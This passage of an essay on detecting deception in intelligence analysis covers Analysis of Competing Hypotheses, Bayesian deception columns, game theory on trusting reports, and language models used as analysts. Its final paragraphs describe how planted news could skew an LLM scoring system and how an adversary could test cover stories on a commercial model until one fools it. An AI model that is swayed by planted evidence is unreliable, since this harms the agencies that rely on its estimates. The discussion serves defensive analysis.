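Each entry in the last row is the product of the entries above it, divided by the sum of the three columns' products. This treats the three items as independent.

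Without the deception column, the same evidence gives a 91% probability of an attack on Calais, because the agents' reports seem to rule out the only alternative. An analyst who left that column out could fill in every other cell sensibly and still be confident in the wrong answer.

If the analyst only counts the items in the table that fit badly, say those below 50%, Calais has two against it and deception has none. Deception will nearly always win such a count, because a clever enough enemy could have arranged almost anything. Using the probabilities limits this advantage. An analyst who started deception at 2% instead of 10%, and added the other 8 points to Calais, would end with deception at 18%.

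### Whether the method works

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method "a surprisingly effective, proven process". Experiments on people have been less encouraging. In one, intelligence analysts who had recently learned the method judged probabilities slightly less accurately than colleagues who used no set method. In another, the version taught to British intelligence staff did not measurably reduce confirmation bias.

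Computers can do the arithmetic. One of the programs that Stech and Elsässer built works out the plans an enemy might follow, then calculates a likelihood ratio for everything an observer might see. It sorts these signs into three groups: those the enemy must hide, those it might fake, and those that are uninformative. An analyst can then send the next reconnaissance flight to look for signs in the first group. *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework* (McNaught, 2011) found that such calculations work better when they include expected evidence that did not appear.

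Stech and Elsässer illustrated their approach with the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which American carriers ambushed a Japanese fleet. They chose the hypotheses and evidence six decades later, so the example explains the method but doesn't test it. Their program for strategic questions also required analysts to supply the probabilities, so an analyst who believed in the conception would have entered probabilities that favored it.

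A language model could fill in the cells instead. Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, have designed a system that does this for news forecasts. For each pair of possible outcomes, a model suggests signs that would distinguish them. It rates how strongly each sign points to each outcome, and then looks for the signs in ten retrieved articles. The score for an outcome *h* adds up, over all articles and signs:

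weight of the sign × presence in the article × how strongly the sign points to *h*

A sign's weight is the variance of its ratings across the outcomes. A sign that points equally to all of them gets a weight of zero, so the Allied raids on the Seine bridges, which fitted both Calais and Normandy, would not have affected the result. But the system has no column for deception. If an enemy planted the same story in five of the ten articles, the score would count it five times.

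Aperstein and colleagues have not yet reported full results, but they plan to base their system's main score on cases in which the outcome broke with the recent past. Eli Zeira, Israel's intelligence chief in 1973, once illustrated the problem this addresses with two parrots, a red one that predicts war every day and a blue one that predicts peace. The blue parrot is right for thousands of days, so its record looks excellent until war begins. However, the red parrot would look excellent if only the cases that broke with the past were scored, so readers also need the score for uneventful cases, which the researchers plan to report separately.

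In a second round, Zhong and colleagues let the 15 models choose from 12 structured techniques used in intelligence work, including ACH, before giving their hypotheses. The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's score by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60, on a scale where about 365 points had separated the best and worst models. A model's score without the techniques barely predicted whether they would help. In some runs, the procedure narrowed the set of candidate hypotheses, which defeats its purpose.

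The experiment did not separate ACH from the other techniques, and newer models may use them better. But an agency should not assume that adding ACH to a model's instructions will improve its estimates. To find out, the agency would have to compare the model with and without ACH on cases that include planted evidence.

### The cost of suspicion

Most deceptions confirm the victim's beliefs, but a machine should not therefore assume that confirming evidence is planted. Suppose an agency's beliefs about an enemy are right 90% of the time. When they are right, a supporting report arrives with a probability of 80%, and when they are wrong, the enemy plants one with the same probability. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a supporting report is evidence neither for nor against the agency's beliefs, and the agency should remain 90% confident in them.

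On these invented figures, nine out of ten supporting reports are true. A system that rejected them all would lose nine true reports for every false one it stopped, including details about places and dates unrelated to the disputed belief.

Suspicion did damage in these cases because people applied it only to evidence they disliked. Stalin called his best source in Berlin a "disinformer", and CIA analysts thought the wall that contradicted Curveball might be a fake. A machine that flagged only the evidence its users liked would have the opposite bias, and its assessments would be no more reliable.

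In another essay in the volume by Daniel and colleagues, Reese uses game theory to ask how often a commander should believe a report of where the enemy will attack. The report may be true or planted, and the commander may believe it or prepare for the opposite. Reese takes surprise to multiply the effect of an operation by at least three, a figure he draws from historical battles. The results for the commander are then:

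| | Report is true | Report is planted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commander believes it | 1 | −3 |
| Commander does the opposite | −3 | 3 |

The enemy can make the commander lose 3 each time by always lying if the commander always believes such reports, or by always telling the truth if the commander never believes them. The commander's best policy is to believe 60% of the reports, chosen at random, which keeps the average loss to 0.6 whatever the enemy does. The enemy's best policy is to tell the truth 60% of the time, so in this game most reports are true even when the deceiver plays ideally.

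The game shows that any fixed rule about trust, whether credulous or suspicious, is dangerous once the enemy knows it. Real analysts, however, have more than one report to go on, and no minister would accept an adviser who decided at random what to believe.

A safer approach is to ask whether the enemy could have planted a report, regardless of its content. Stech and Elsässer distinguish local deception, such as one lying agent, from global deception, which must keep many channels consistent for months. The British scientist R. V. Jones, whose work they cite, suggested checking the variation in signals as well as their average, because faked signals may vary too little. A program could run that check on years of radio traffic, but the check would not have caught Curveball, whose deception was local.

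Reese also calculated that if the enemy can find out what the commander believes, it avoids the ambush, and the commander's average loss rises from 0.6 to 1. In 1944 the Allies needed codebreakers to learn what the Germans believed. If a defence ministry relied on a commercial model, an adversary could buy access to the same model and try out cover stories on it until one worked. The ministry's secret files and instructions would make its version behave somewhat differently, but the adversary would start with a good idea of which stories were likely to work on it.
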